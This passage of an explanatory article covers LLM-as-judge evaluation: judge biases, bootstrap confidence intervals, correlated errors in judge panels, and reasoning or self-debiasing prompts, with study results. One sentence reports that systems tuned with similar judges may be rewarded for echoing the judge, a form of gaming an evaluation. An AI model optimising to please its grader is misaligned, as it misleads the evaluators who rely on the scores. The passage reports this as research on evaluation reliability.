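Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked the systems almost as the voters did, although they often disagreed with individual votes. Both placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters placed it seventh. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, although it is an OpenAI model. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. People voted for the answers they liked, whether or not those answers were correct, so a judge with stricter standards would score badly here.

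None of these studies varies the quality gap and the presence of an answer key independently, so it is unclear which matters more. For novels, rankings are safest when the quality gap is large. In the DeepMind study, Gemini graded its own answers about *The Wild Huntress* as so much more accurate with the whole book than from memory that few biases could reverse the order. The gap between two systems that both have the whole book may be smaller than the judge's bias.

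### What repeated trials and confidence intervals cover

Repeated trials can't remove a steady preference, and they tend to add little accuracy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, taking the best of several verdicts tripled the computation for Qwen 3 4B and raised its accuracy on four groups of general questions by about one percentage point on average.

New questions are more useful than repeats, but only with a suitable judge. Han and Kim found that 25 verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. Individual human votes were noisier, and eight pairs required at least 50 votes. With GPT-6 Luna, most pairs remained unsettled even in the largest samples.

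A confidence interval shows how much a ranking might change with different questions. It is usually calculated with the bootstrap. For a test with 200 questions, a program draws 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts on those questions. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The program should draw whole questions, not single verdicts. Seven systems produce 21 verdicts per question, and a false premise in the question, such as a meeting between Fantine and the bishop, can spoil all of them. Treating the 4,200 verdicts as independent would therefore make the interval too narrow. If the questions come from many novels, drawing whole novels is even safer.

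Even a correctly calculated confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation in a judge's verdicts, not for the judge's bias. In the example of X and Y, X is the better system, but the biased judge would give it a win rate of 40 per cent over 1,000 questions, with an interval of about 37 to 43 per cent. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) criticizes the common practice of treating judges as perfectly accurate and allowing only for sampling variation. A researcher can show some of the uncertainty that the interval leaves out by reporting a separate ranking for each of several judges.

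### Nine judges with two votes

A panel of judges should cancel out individual biases if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

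Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By a similar estimate, ten human annotators were worth between four and six votes.

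All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent these shared errors, because each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two related tasks and a test of chat preferences, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

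These tasks are very different from literary essays, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for rubric scores. No jury reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets, including one of long-form answers.

Matching the best judge is a demanding standard, however, because a researcher without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote reached a tau of 0.78, below the two best judges but far above GPT-6 Luna's 0.17. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

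Two judges can agree and still be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each judged 22 of the 23 pairs of systems correctly, and both got the same pair wrong. Accepting a result only when Haiku and GPT-6 Luna agreed removed most of Luna's errors, but it gave a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

Evidence on cheap panels is mixed. *Replacing Judges with Juries* found that several small models could outperform one large judge. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper panels matched developers' judgments of poor long-form texts less well than panels of the strongest models did. Literary answers are more like those texts than like short factual answers. Still, more expensive judges aren't always better. In Han and Kim's study, two of the three cheap judges were closer to the voters than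 the two larger Claude models were.

Another option is to give better judges more weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability instead of counting all judges equally. In Kohli's main test, weighting judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points, because weights can't correct a mistake that most judges share. A panel also can't help much if developers have tuned their systems with similar judges. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that a leaderboard then rewards systems for echoing the judge.

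Human labels can expose a shared bias, but many are still needed even with a model judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

### Can a judge reason its way out of a bias?

Models trained to reason before they answer are often better judges, at least on questions with clear labels. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's average accuracy by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. The gain was 19 points on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the judge was already 95 per cent accurate. Reasoning also raised the judge's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped, from 83 to 91 per cent.

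Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before judging is less dependable. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested judges on many language tasks and found that such explanations did not reliably improve agreement with people. In Jeong and colleagues' test, they lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0 to 63.0 per cent. With Kohli's nine judges, they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent, so more agreement within a panel may not mean more accuracy.

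Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two more specific prompts. With the first, the judge reads a warning about a particular bias before it decides. With the second, called self-debiasing, the judge checks its own verdict for that bias and then decides again. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0 to 78.2 per cent.

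Wrong answers with invented citations were among the hardest cases for the judges. The table shows how often they chose a correct answer over one of these.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Self-debiasing | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes with the ordinary prompt. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62. When checking its verdict, the judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged the verdict unbiased.

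A warning about quotations would be easy to add to a literary judge's prompt, but these results probably overstate how much it would help. Only the wrong answers in this test had citations, so a judge that marked down every answer with a citation would have scored 100 per cent. The same judge would mark down an essay for quoting "It is your soul that I buy from you", even where the line proves the essay's point. A fair test would include pairs in which the better answer contains a quotation.
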